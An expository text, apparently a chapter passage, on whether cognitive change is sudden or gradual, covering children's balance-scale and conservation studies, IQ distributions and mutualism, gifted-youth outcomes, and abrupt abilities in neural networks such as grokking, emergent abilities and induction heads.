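Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, looked for five signs of a sudden change from Rule I to Rule II: bimodality, a gap, sudden jumps, hysteresis and divergence. They did not include slow recovery. They tested 314 children aged 6 to 10 in one experiment and 302 in another, and found every sign except divergence.

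*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) gives figures for the first experiment. On a short test where Rule I should earn 1 point and Rule II should earn 4, 52% of the children scored 1 and 24% scored 4. Only 13% scored 2 or 3. In the test for hysteresis, both sides had equal weights. The difference in distance grew from item to item and then shrank, which made it easier and then harder to notice.

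| Pattern of answers | Children (of 314) |
|---|---|
| Began to use distance and kept using it | 26 |
| Stopped using distance at a smaller difference than where they began (hysteresis) | 7 |
| Stopped at the same difference where they began | 11 |

Nearly two-thirds of the children used one rule throughout. No child showed hysteresis in a control test that changed only the shade of the weights, but nine still began to use distance and kept using it. Practice alone may therefore explain some of the 26 jumps. Seven cases of hysteresis are few, although the model predicts it only in children who are close to changing.

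### A gradual learner with the same signs

Schapiro and McClelland then showed that an artificial neural network could produce the same four signs. Without being given any rules, the network learned from examples of scales by making small adjustments to its connections. An early version showed two clusters of scores and a partial gap, but no jumps or hysteresis, because nothing in it changed during a test. They added random noise and let each answer slightly shift the network's attention to weight and distance. In 1,680 test sessions, this version showed hysteresis 2.0% of the time and sudden jumps 5.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% and 8.3% among the children.

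This makes the four signs much weaker evidence, but a gradual mechanism does not by itself contradict the cusp model, which also starts from gradual causes. The two sides disagree about whether the child's behaviour passes through a middle state. Of the 54 children who scored 1 at the start of the session and higher at the end, 31 finished with 2 or 3. This suggests many children become gradually more sensitive to distance, although on such a short test one careless mistake could also turn a 4 into a 3.

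But the network made large leaps less often than the children. Eleven children jumped only when the difference in distance was 4 or 5, which is hard to explain as a slight increase in sensitivity. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have switched abruptly to an explicit rule.

*Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, 2003) describes development on such tasks as stable periods of rule-like behaviour separated by short transitions. In its computer model, a learner either notices distance or does not, and is more likely to notice it again after using it once. This can also produce jumps and hysteresis, so we cannot tell the two mechanisms apart from those signs alone.

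### Overlapping waves

Siegler later moved away from the idea that a child has one rule at a time. In his 1996 *overlapping waves* theory, a child knows several strategies at once and chooses among them for each problem. Over time, better strategies become more common and worse ones fade, so a graph of their use looks like a series of overlapping waves.

The evidence comes mainly from *microgenetic* studies, in which researchers observe a child solving problems again and again during a period of change. In one of the best known, published in 1989, Siegler and Eric Jenkins spent about 11 weeks watching four- and five-year-olds who added by counting out both numbers from one. Most of the children discovered the shortcut of starting from the larger number, so for 2 + 5 they would say "5, 6, 7". But they kept using their old methods for many problems. They used the shortcut much more once they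 met problems such as 2 + 21, where counting from one takes a long time. The discoveries did not usually follow a failure, since the old method had been giving the right answers.

A child either counts from one or does not, so the mechanism used on a single problem can change completely even though the child as a whole changes gradually.

The cusp model and overlapping waves make different predictions about a child in the middle of a change. If a child chooses at random between two strategies on each of six items, and one always succeeds and the other always fails, she has a 78% chance of getting two, three or four items right. In the cusp model, she should get nearly all or nearly none right on a given day, even if she switches between days. In the long study of conservation, about 80% of the response patterns fitted either the height rule or full conservation. Most of those patterns came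 from children who were not changing, but 24 of the 31 children who did change switched rapidly, which also counts against a long period of mixing. The cusp model therefore fits conservation better than overlapping waves does, although the reverse is true for early addition.

Other evidence fits both readings. Some children talk about the height of the water while their hands indicate its width, which suggests that they have two ideas at once. Van der Maas and Molenaar count such mismatches as the instability before a jump, but a child with several competing strategies could produce them too.

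### The vocabulary spurt

Sometime in their second year, many children start to learn new words much faster. Psychologists have proposed that a child of this age suddenly realises that everything has a name, or begins to use the words she knows to work out new ones. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, shows that learning speeds up without either change, as long as children learn many words at once and there are fewer easy words than moderately hard ones.

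In his model, a child is learning 10,000 words at once. Every word gains one point at each time step, and the child knows it once it has enough points. The number needed varies in a bell curve centred on 4,000. If the standard deviation is 1,000, the child's vocabulary grows like this:

| Time steps | Words known | Learned in the last 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 227 | 214 |
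| 3,000 | 1,586 | 1,359 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 3,414 |

The child learns about 16 times as many words in the second interval as in the first, yet she makes progress on each word at the same rate throughout. The number of words she learns in any interval is the number whose difficulty falls within it. Learning also sped up when McMurray made each known word slightly hinder the learning of others, and when he estimated difficulty from how often people use 2,000 common English words. Faster learning is therefore no evidence for a naming insight, though his result does not rule one out.

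Most children may not have a distinct spurt. Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, compared two growth curves for each of 38 children, one that shifts from a slow rate to a fast one and one that speeds up steadily. The first curve fitted better for only five children. Moore and ten Bosch (2009), in *Modelling vocabulary growth from birth to young adulthood*, found that a single growth curve adequately fitted data from almost 1,800 children. Even the five exceptions need not have started learning in a new way, because McMurray's model also produces an S-shaped curve.

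### Which changes are transitions

Conservation of liquid is the strongest candidate for a transition. Scores cluster at two values, and most of the children who changed did so within weeks, switching from one way of answering to another, sometimes with a characteristic mistake in between. Reliable evidence of hysteresis or slow recovery would make the case much stronger. The change from Rule I to Rule II on the balance scale may be abrupt in some children and gradual in others. Early addition involves new mechanisms but no sharp transition, and vocabulary growth can speed up without new mechanisms or a sharp transition.

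Whether conservation is also a change of reach depends on what younger children could learn with help. In 1969 Rochel Gelman trained five-year-olds who had failed conservation tasks to ignore misleading features such as the length of a row of counters. Many of them then gave correct answers about liquid too, which the training had not covered. Van der Maas and Molenaar would reply that training works only on children already close to the change, and that one low score is not enough to tell how close a child is. If they are right, conservation is out of reach for some children for a time. This would still differ from a limit that separates two kinds of mind, because nearly all of these children later learn conservation without special training.

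None of this shows that the whole mind develops in stages. Piaget found that children usually understand that the amount of clay stays the same a year or two before they understand that its weight does, and that they understand volume later still. He called these delays *décalage*, but they fit poorly with a theory in which children use one structure to solve all these problems. The cusp equation does not establish a general stage either, because it describes a single change in a single kind of behaviour. A general stage would require the same child to change on many different tasks at about the same time.

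Some evidence points to broader change. Robert McCall and colleagues reported in 1977 that young children's rankings on mental tests are less stable at certain ages, close to those at which stage theories predict a transition. But rankings could also shift because the tests for older children contain different kinds of items. On the balance scale, only a minority of adolescents and adults reach the last rule, which is to multiply weight by distance, so someone who has understood the water glasses for decades may still have to guess which side will fall.

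## Differences among people: how wide the human range is

Adults differ in what they manage to work out, as the balance scale shows. Turing suspected that some of these differences are in kind, with only a few human minds above the critical size. If he was right, people should fall into separate groups, but the way test publishers construct IQ scores would hide those groups.

### How IQ scores get their bell shape

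A publisher typically gives a new IQ test to a large sample of people, ranks those of the same age by how many questions they got right, and converts the ranks into scores that fit a bell curve. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score of 115 therefore means that someone did better than about 84% of people of the same age, and 130 means better than about 98%.

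Suppose that in a sample of 100 children, half get between 10 and 20 questions right on a test and the other half get between 40 and 50. The best child in the lower half ranks just below the worst child in the upper half, so converting ranks to IQs gives them scores of about 99.8 and 100.2, even though they are at least 20 questions apart. On many real tests the raw marks would form a rough bell even without the conversion, but the bell shape of IQ scores is not evidence that ability is continuous.

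The curve fails at the low end. It predicts that about 4 people in 10,000 have an IQ below 50, but surveys of whole districts have found roughly 30 to 40. Many of the extra cases have a single cause, such as the additional chromosome in Down syndrome. A 2016 study of more than a million pairs of siblings by Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues supports this explanation. The siblings of people with mild intellectual disability scored below average themselves, as we would expect if many shared genes and circumstances each have a small effect. The siblings of people with severe disability scored about average, which suggests that the severe disability had a cause the siblings didn't share.

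So there is a break among people, at least in what causes differences in ability. There can also be a break in what people are able to learn, since some people with severe disabilities never learn to read despite years of teaching. But this break separates typical development from damaged development. Geneticists know of many single mutations that greatly reduce ability but none that raises it by a comparable amount.

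### Many genes of small effect

Across the rest of the range, the genetic differences are very numerous, and each has a tiny effect. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA and test scores of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. Even with all the variants they measured, they could predict only about 5% of the differences in scores.

Suppose 1,000 genetic variants each add the same small amount to ability, and everyone has an even chance of carrying each one. The average person would carry 500, and about two-thirds of people would carry between 484 and 516. Each extra variant would add less than one IQ point, so ability would vary almost continuously across people, without gaps.

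Many small causes can still have an all-or-nothing effect. Geneticists explain cleft lip as appearing when the combined risk from many genes and the environment passes a threshold. Ability could have a similar threshold, but no family line would stay on one side of it for long, because each child inherits a new mixture of the parents' genetic variants. Parents just above the threshold would have many children below it.

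### One cause or many skills that help each other

In 1904, Charles Spearman reported the correlations behind *g*, the general factor in mental test scores, and he later proposed that a single general intelligence causes them. According to *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022), the basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century. If *g* is a real property of the brain, such as its speed or working memory, it could be the control parameter that a theory of levels needs.

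The correlations do not establish that *g* is a single cause. *g* could be like temperature, which makes the thermometers in a room agree by causing all their readings, or like an economic index, which summarises an economy without causing anything in it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives both examples and points out that, after a century of research, researchers still do not agree on what *g* is.

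*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed an explanation without a common cause. It compares the mind to a lake. If lakes with clearer water also have more plants and more fish, there need not be a single factor behind all three, because each may help the others. Mental skills may do the same as a child grows up. For example, a good memory helps a child find better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The paper calls this *mutualism*.

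In their model, a skill xᵢ grows at the rate

aᵢxᵢ(Kᵢ − xᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ.

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level skill i would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps skill i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ, where the sum runs over all the other skills. With 16 skills and every M equal to 0.05, each skill gets help from 15 others, and these M values add up to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. The average skill therefore ends up at 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times the average K.

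Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose K values were independent, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. The fully developed skills still correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well, because a high limit for one skill had raised all the other skills. Two people could then have the same overall score, one because of an excellent memory and the other because none of their limits was low.

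The multiplier, 1/(1 − 15M), has the same form as the formula for Turing's chain of ideas. It is 4 when M is 0.05 and 10 when M is 0.06, and growth has no limit when M reaches about 0.067. Van der Maas and colleagues treat unlimited growth as unrealistic and keep M the same for everyone. But if M differed between species, slightly stronger links between skills could lead to much greater ability in every skill. This is only a possibility, because van der Maas and colleagues chose M for their simulations rather than measuring it.

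Correlations at one age cannot settle whether mutualism or the *g* model is right, since the simplest versions of both predict the same pattern. Testing the same people again as they develop can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit et al., 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Mutualism fitted the data better than the *g* model in both studies, but the researchers did not change one skill to see whether the other followed.

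The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that if the links build up during development, skills should correlate weakly in young children, but *g* seems stable from about age three. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that his main premise is wrong. They also suggest that all the accounts may be partly true, with working memory, for instance, helping more skills than most abilities do.

This kind of network can produce either degrees or types. In another version, van der Maas and colleagues adapt the Ising model of a magnet, replacing its arrows with ideas and strategies. People's scores spread out around a middle value when the links between these are weak, but cluster at two values when the links are strong. The researchers expect clusters on tasks such as the water glasses, where a child can hold a consistent wrong idea, but not for most abilities, such as arithmetic.

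### Whether extra ability stops mattering

Some writers think that ability matters only up to a point, often put at an IQ of 120, and that practice counts for much more beyond it. Ordinary tests are a poor way to check this because the most able people get nearly everything right. In 1972 the psychologist Julian Stanley avoided this problem by giving 450 bright 12- to 14-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam for people several years older. His Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has since followed some 5,000 people, according to *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016).

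Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, conclude in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021) that there is no threshold. They divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1% into quarters by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have achievements such as doctorates, patents and scientific publications.

They also report on two groups who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, 320 people from Stanley's study and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University. In the Stanley group, 44% had doctorates and 15% had patents. In the Duke group, 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents. In the general population, under 2% have doctorates and about 1% have patents. Clynes reports that people in the top 1% earn advanced degrees at about 25 times the general rate, and that those in the top 0.01%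 earn PhDs at about 50 times the general rate. The multiple thus roughly doubled for scores 100 times as rare.

Other outcomes differ less. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015) reports that 4.1% of people in two less select groups had tenure at a major research university after four decades. Among the top 1 in 10,000, the figures after about three decades were 7.5% for Stanley's group and 4.3% for Duke's.

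A high score at 13 may also reflect good schools and ambitious parents, who keep helping afterward. The Toronto psychologist Dona Matthews told Clynes that a low score means practically nothing, since so many things can depress it, and talent searches miss many able children in poor and rural districts. Nobody knows how those children would have done with the same chances. Opportunity clearly matters even among the children selected, since those who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than equally able children who did not.

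*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* partly answers this objection. Among 1,586 people in the top 1%, those with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication than others with the same highest degree. So better access to degrees cannot explain the whole pattern, although people with the same degree may still differ in contacts and encouragement.

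The results are evidence against a point where ability stops mattering, but other things may still matter a great deal. Lubinski and Benbow found that the graduate students who later became leaders in science had been more interested in their subject and had given it more time. They suggest that exceptional people may have more of the qualities that help everyone, rather than a unique quality.

There is also little sign that the ablest people can grasp things that others cannot. At 12, Joseph Bates, the boy who prompted Stanley's study, was teaching graduate students a programming language, but they could learn it too. Lubinski says that children like him often need only "earlier access to what's already available to older kids". This describes a difference in speed, and leaves open whether the ablest adults make discoveries that others could not make in any amount of time.

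### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, argues that differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the whole range of possible minds. On his scale, the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together, with a mouse far below them. He argues that people see a vast distance between the two because they mostly compare themselves with one another. Since human brains have nearly the same design, he thinks a machine that reached the lower end of the human range might soon pass the upper end.

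*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that the human range is substantial. It cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

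Neither figure measures the distance between minds very well. A contest with easier problems would have had few zeros. Shockley suggested that productivity depends on several abilities multiplied together, such as choosing a good problem, working on it well and writing up the result. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight such abilities would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). Ordinary differences are therefore enough to produce a few extraordinarily productive people, which is also what we would expect to see if some minds were super-critical in Turing's sense.

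Machines offer another measure, the time that programmers needed to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. AI Impacts has collected several cases:

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any person | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to better than any person | more than 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to better than any person | more than 30 years |
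| StarCraft, a video game | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Classifying the ImageNet photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The figure for Go comes from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and those for draughts, StarCraft and images come from other summaries by AI Impacts (2020). Progress within the range could be uneven. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs improved fairly gradually for years, then went from never having beaten a professional to beating a champion in about six months.

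Chess is the most useful case because a gap in Elo ratings has a constant meaning. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the available points, whether both are weak or both are strong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating at 2,882, a range of about 2,080 points. A program from 1957, probably the first that could play a complete game, was already at around 800. The best program in 2020 was at 3,558, less than 700 points above the highest human rating. The early ratings are uncertain, and people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents, but the range among human players is wide.

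However, the comparison is better evidence about skill than about minds. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the record for the highest human chess rating, was once a beginner, so a single brain can cross nearly the whole range with practice. The time AI took to cross that range also depended on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem. All of these cases predate today's large language models, and most are games. AI Impacts itself warns that general intelligence may behave differently.

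### From people to species

The similarity of human brains is weaker evidence for a narrow range than it seems. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, but an inventor whose first car is equally slow may need two centuries to catch up. Similarly, the most able people's brains may have fewer faults than other people's, not a better design.

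Grace adds that harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if the basic design were hard to improve. This fits the large effects of single mutations at the low end of the range. But she offers no genetic data, and many of the common variants with small effects may not usefully count as faults. Either way, we can't infer how much a new design could raise ability from how easily a mutation lowers it.

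A smooth range among people is also compatible with a sharp break between people and apes. A physicist who measured only magnets well below the critical temperature would see their magnetisation vary smoothly and find no sign of the transition, because all the magnets would be on the same side of it. People share the same basic wiring and belong to one interbreeding population, so they may likewise all be on the same side of a threshold that other apes have not crossed.

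A direct test would give many people and many apes the same task and compare the slowest healthy adults with the quickest apes. Overlap would suggest a difference of degree on that task. A wide gap would be consistent with a break between levels, though extinct species might have filled it. The colour-sequence experiment with bonobos and students tested too few of each to show the full range of either species.

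## Artificial neural networks: sudden abilities in training and with scale

Artificial neural networks allow experiments that are impossible with apes or children. Researchers can train hundreds of copies of one design that differ in only one respect, save each copy at every stage of its learning and examine every connection afterwards.

An artificial neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, that turns an input into an output. During training, a computer gives the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the *loss*. For a network that gives a probability to each possible answer, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over the examples, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. A network that gives 113 possible answers equal probability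 has a loss of about 4.7, and one that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01.

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its *scale* is its number of parameters, the amount of text it trains on or the amount of computing used to train it. Nearly all are *transformers*, networks built in layers, with components called attention heads that carry information from one place in the text to another. As scale increases, the loss on ordinary text falls along a smooth curve. Researchers disagree about whether particular abilities improve as smoothly.

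### Learning long after memorising

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this *modular addition*, and it works for a clock with any number of hours. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on this and similar operations, mostly on a 97-hour clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing about the symbol for 5 indicated that it comes after 4. Each network trained on part of the table of answers and had to fill in the rest.

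In their best-known run, the network learned division on this clock from half of the table. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps of training. On the other half it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues called this delayed success *grokking*. The improvement took up most of the run, but it looks more abrupt on their graph because the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

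The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, when the network had 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point made learning take 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, learning would take five to eight times as long with five points removed. With plenty of data, the network improved on the training examples and new ones at nearly the same time. For a few formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

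Grokking also occurs in tasks other than arithmetic and in models other than neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute the delay to a mismatch between how errors on training examples and errors on new examples depend on the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, a standard way of fitting a straight line to data.

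### The procedure inside the network

Power and colleagues noticed that some of their networks had arranged the numbers in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out why in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

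cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).

A similar rule gives the sine. In effect, the network turns a dial by the first number and then by the second. For every possible answer c, it then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer, because the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and is lower for all the others.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

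Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing nearly everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the simplified output predicted the right answers better than the original did.

Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the choice of frequencies to a lottery, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage. Other training settings can lead to a different procedure for the same sums, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

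### A gradual change behind a sudden score

Once they knew the procedure, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it the network had learned after any number of epochs, or passes through the training examples. They tested how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training examples without them.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
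|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the examples | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation procedure formed and gradually took over from memory | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded | Rose to nearly 100% |

They think the main cause was *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training. Thousands of memorised answers require larger weights than one rule that covers them all, so weight decay favours the rule. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues' best-known run didn't use it, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause.

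The loss on new sums also fell suddenly, so the jump in performance was not caused by the way answers were scored. The network's mechanism changed completely too, but most of that change took place over about 8,000 epochs in which the score hardly moved. The network's reach did not change, because it could always learn the rule with enough training. A child who suddenly understands that pouring liquid into a different glass does not change its amount may have built up the idea in a similar way, but psychologists cannot examine the mechanism of the child's reasoning to check.

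A gradual build-up can end in a phase transition, as when water is heated steadily until it boils. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's mathematical analysis of a two-layer network. In that theory, memorising and generalising are two competing states, and grokking is an abrupt transition from the first to the second, with hysteresis.

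### Abilities missing from smaller language models

The argument about large language models began in 2022, when Deep Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a model's loss improves predictably with scale but some of its abilities do not. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives their figures for three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

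In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples. Their definition is narrower than the one in physics, where emergence does not require a jump.

The addition figures are weak evidence of a jump, because the largest model was 13 times the size of the next largest. If the answer has three digits and a model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit rose by 21 points between the first two models, while size roughly doubled. It rose by another 50 points between the second model and the largest, while size increased 13-fold, which is a slower rise per doubling.

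Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the same point in 2023 with their partial-credit scoring. They also gave the models many more questions. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100, so a short test misses the start of the curve. With enough questions, even the share of completely correct answers rose from small values without an obvious break.

Their critics replied that a logarithmic axis makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed a large collection of tasks and found few signs of emergence, but they used a demanding standard, which required the total rise across all the models to be more than 100 times the median rise from one model to the next. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from successive models would look like a jump to most people, but the ratio is only 8.5.

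Wei and colleagues found that loss on a task usually improved smoothly even when accuracy did not. But on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, scores rose sharply even under measures that gave partial credit.

### Ability plotted against loss

In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them repeatedly during training and plotted the results against each model's loss (its error in predicting ordinary text) rather than its size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On two sets of exam questions and two sets of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose quickly. Part of the apparent threshold in size was therefore a threshold in how well a model predicts text, which a smaller model may also reach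 with more training.

But two models can have the same loss and different abilities. In 2025 Elhady and colleagues gave two copies of the language model Llama 2 further training in Basque. One copy's training text was all Basque, and the other's was 20% English. They became equally good at predicting Basque. The copy with some English then gained eight percentage points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, but the Basque-only copy never made a similar gain. Without English, it had quickly lost most of its ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

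Gu and colleagues (2025) suggested why a threshold might exist. They mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. Models also began to learn them only above a critical size, and the transition appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy.

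They compare a model to someone packing a bag of limited size, who takes whatever is worth most for the space. Suppose a model of size M has a loss of A/M^α + C on web text. Using one more unit of capacity for web text reduces that loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Using the unit to store a biographical fact instead reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. The fact is therefore worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1). If α is 0.3, for example, a model 10 times as large will learn facts about 20 times as rare.

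This is an abrupt effect of a gradual cause, but it doesn't necessarily limit what the smaller model could learn. The model has enough capacity to store the biographies but uses it for something else, so it might well learn them if it were trained only on biographies.

### Hundreds of copies of the same network

Large models are expensive to train, so researchers usually train only one of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small transformers of each size. Models of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

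At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size. Suppose successful copies score 90% and the others score zero. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. Someone who trained one copy of each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

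The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer. So the gap between copies was real, even though the odds of success changed smoothly. Very small differences at the start can change the result. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a study in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as replacing all of them.

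Zhao and colleagues also found a sharper boundary at smaller sizes. One-layer networks added numbers perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the layer was. Highly successful copies appeared suddenly at three layers. This may be a change of reach, but the one-layer networks' repeated failure doesn't prove that one layer cannot do it.

They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies of the model, replaced part of each with random weights, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. When they made up 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or above. When they made up more than 20%, all the copies scored about 25% or more. Guessing among four options gives 25%,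 so the main difference was probably whether a copy had learned to reply with one of the four letters.

Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on 12 tests and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. But those models differed in design and training data. If each family of models has a threshold at a different size, the pooled results will look smooth even if every family improves suddenly.

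Researchers can also look for hysteresis by shrinking a trained model and checking whether it keeps abilities that a model of that size would not have learned. Ma and colleagues (2026) found that compression reduces a model's performance only slightly until a point where performance collapses. They also compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to take up about as much space as a 1-billion-parameter model, and it scored 55 on a science test, against 45 for the smaller model. This looks like hysteresis, but the two models had different training data, and Meta had made the smaller one partly by cutting down a larger model.

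### Sudden changes in small transformers

One of the best-documented sudden changes in the training of language models involves a small circuit. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" later appears again. One attention head marks each word with the word that came before it. Another, called an *induction head*, uses those marks to find what followed "Mrs" last time and predicts "Dalloway". The same circuit can continue any repeated pattern, including one that never appeared in the model's training data.

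*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes Catherine Olsson and colleagues' study of 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period, after about 2.5 to 5 billion pieces of text. At the same time, the models became much better at using what came earlier in a text. Having more text to go on had reduced the loss by less than 0.15 before this period, but reduced it by about 0.4 afterwards, enough to make the right word about 1.5 times as probable.

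A one-layer model can't build this circuit, because the induction head needs the output of the other head. Such a model can only memorise particular combinations of words. The limit follows from how the system works, as it does for the machine that matches brackets, so this is a better example of a change of reach than most. It is still a modest example, because every large language model has many layers.

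Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked how long its words were, how many were real and how varied its vocabulary was. These measures changed together early in training, with no unusual change in the loss. They take this as evidence of a phase transition.

Counting real words has the same weakness as marking only the final answer to a long multiplication, because a five-letter word counts only if all five characters are correct. The measures are also not independent, because they all depend on whether the model can spell.

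### Links between skills

Physicists call the sudden appearance of a giant cluster in a random network *percolation*, and some researchers think it could explain why several abilities appear together.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) tests the idea on transformers that learn an artificial language. The language has rules of grammar and rules about which properties an object can have, much as a person can be tall or asleep but a number cannot. Performance on several tasks improved suddenly when the model learned these two kinds of rule.

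To estimate the threshold, suppose there are n objects and m properties, and the training text contains a random share p of the links between them. Each object has about pm known properties, and each of those leads to about pn objects. So one object leads to about p²nm others, and a giant cluster forms when this number passes 1. With 1,000 objects and 4,000 properties, that takes only about 2,000 of the 4 million possible links. Below the threshold the model has isolated facts, but above it most objects that appear in the text are connected through shared properties, which gives the model a basis for guessing combinations that the text does not contain.

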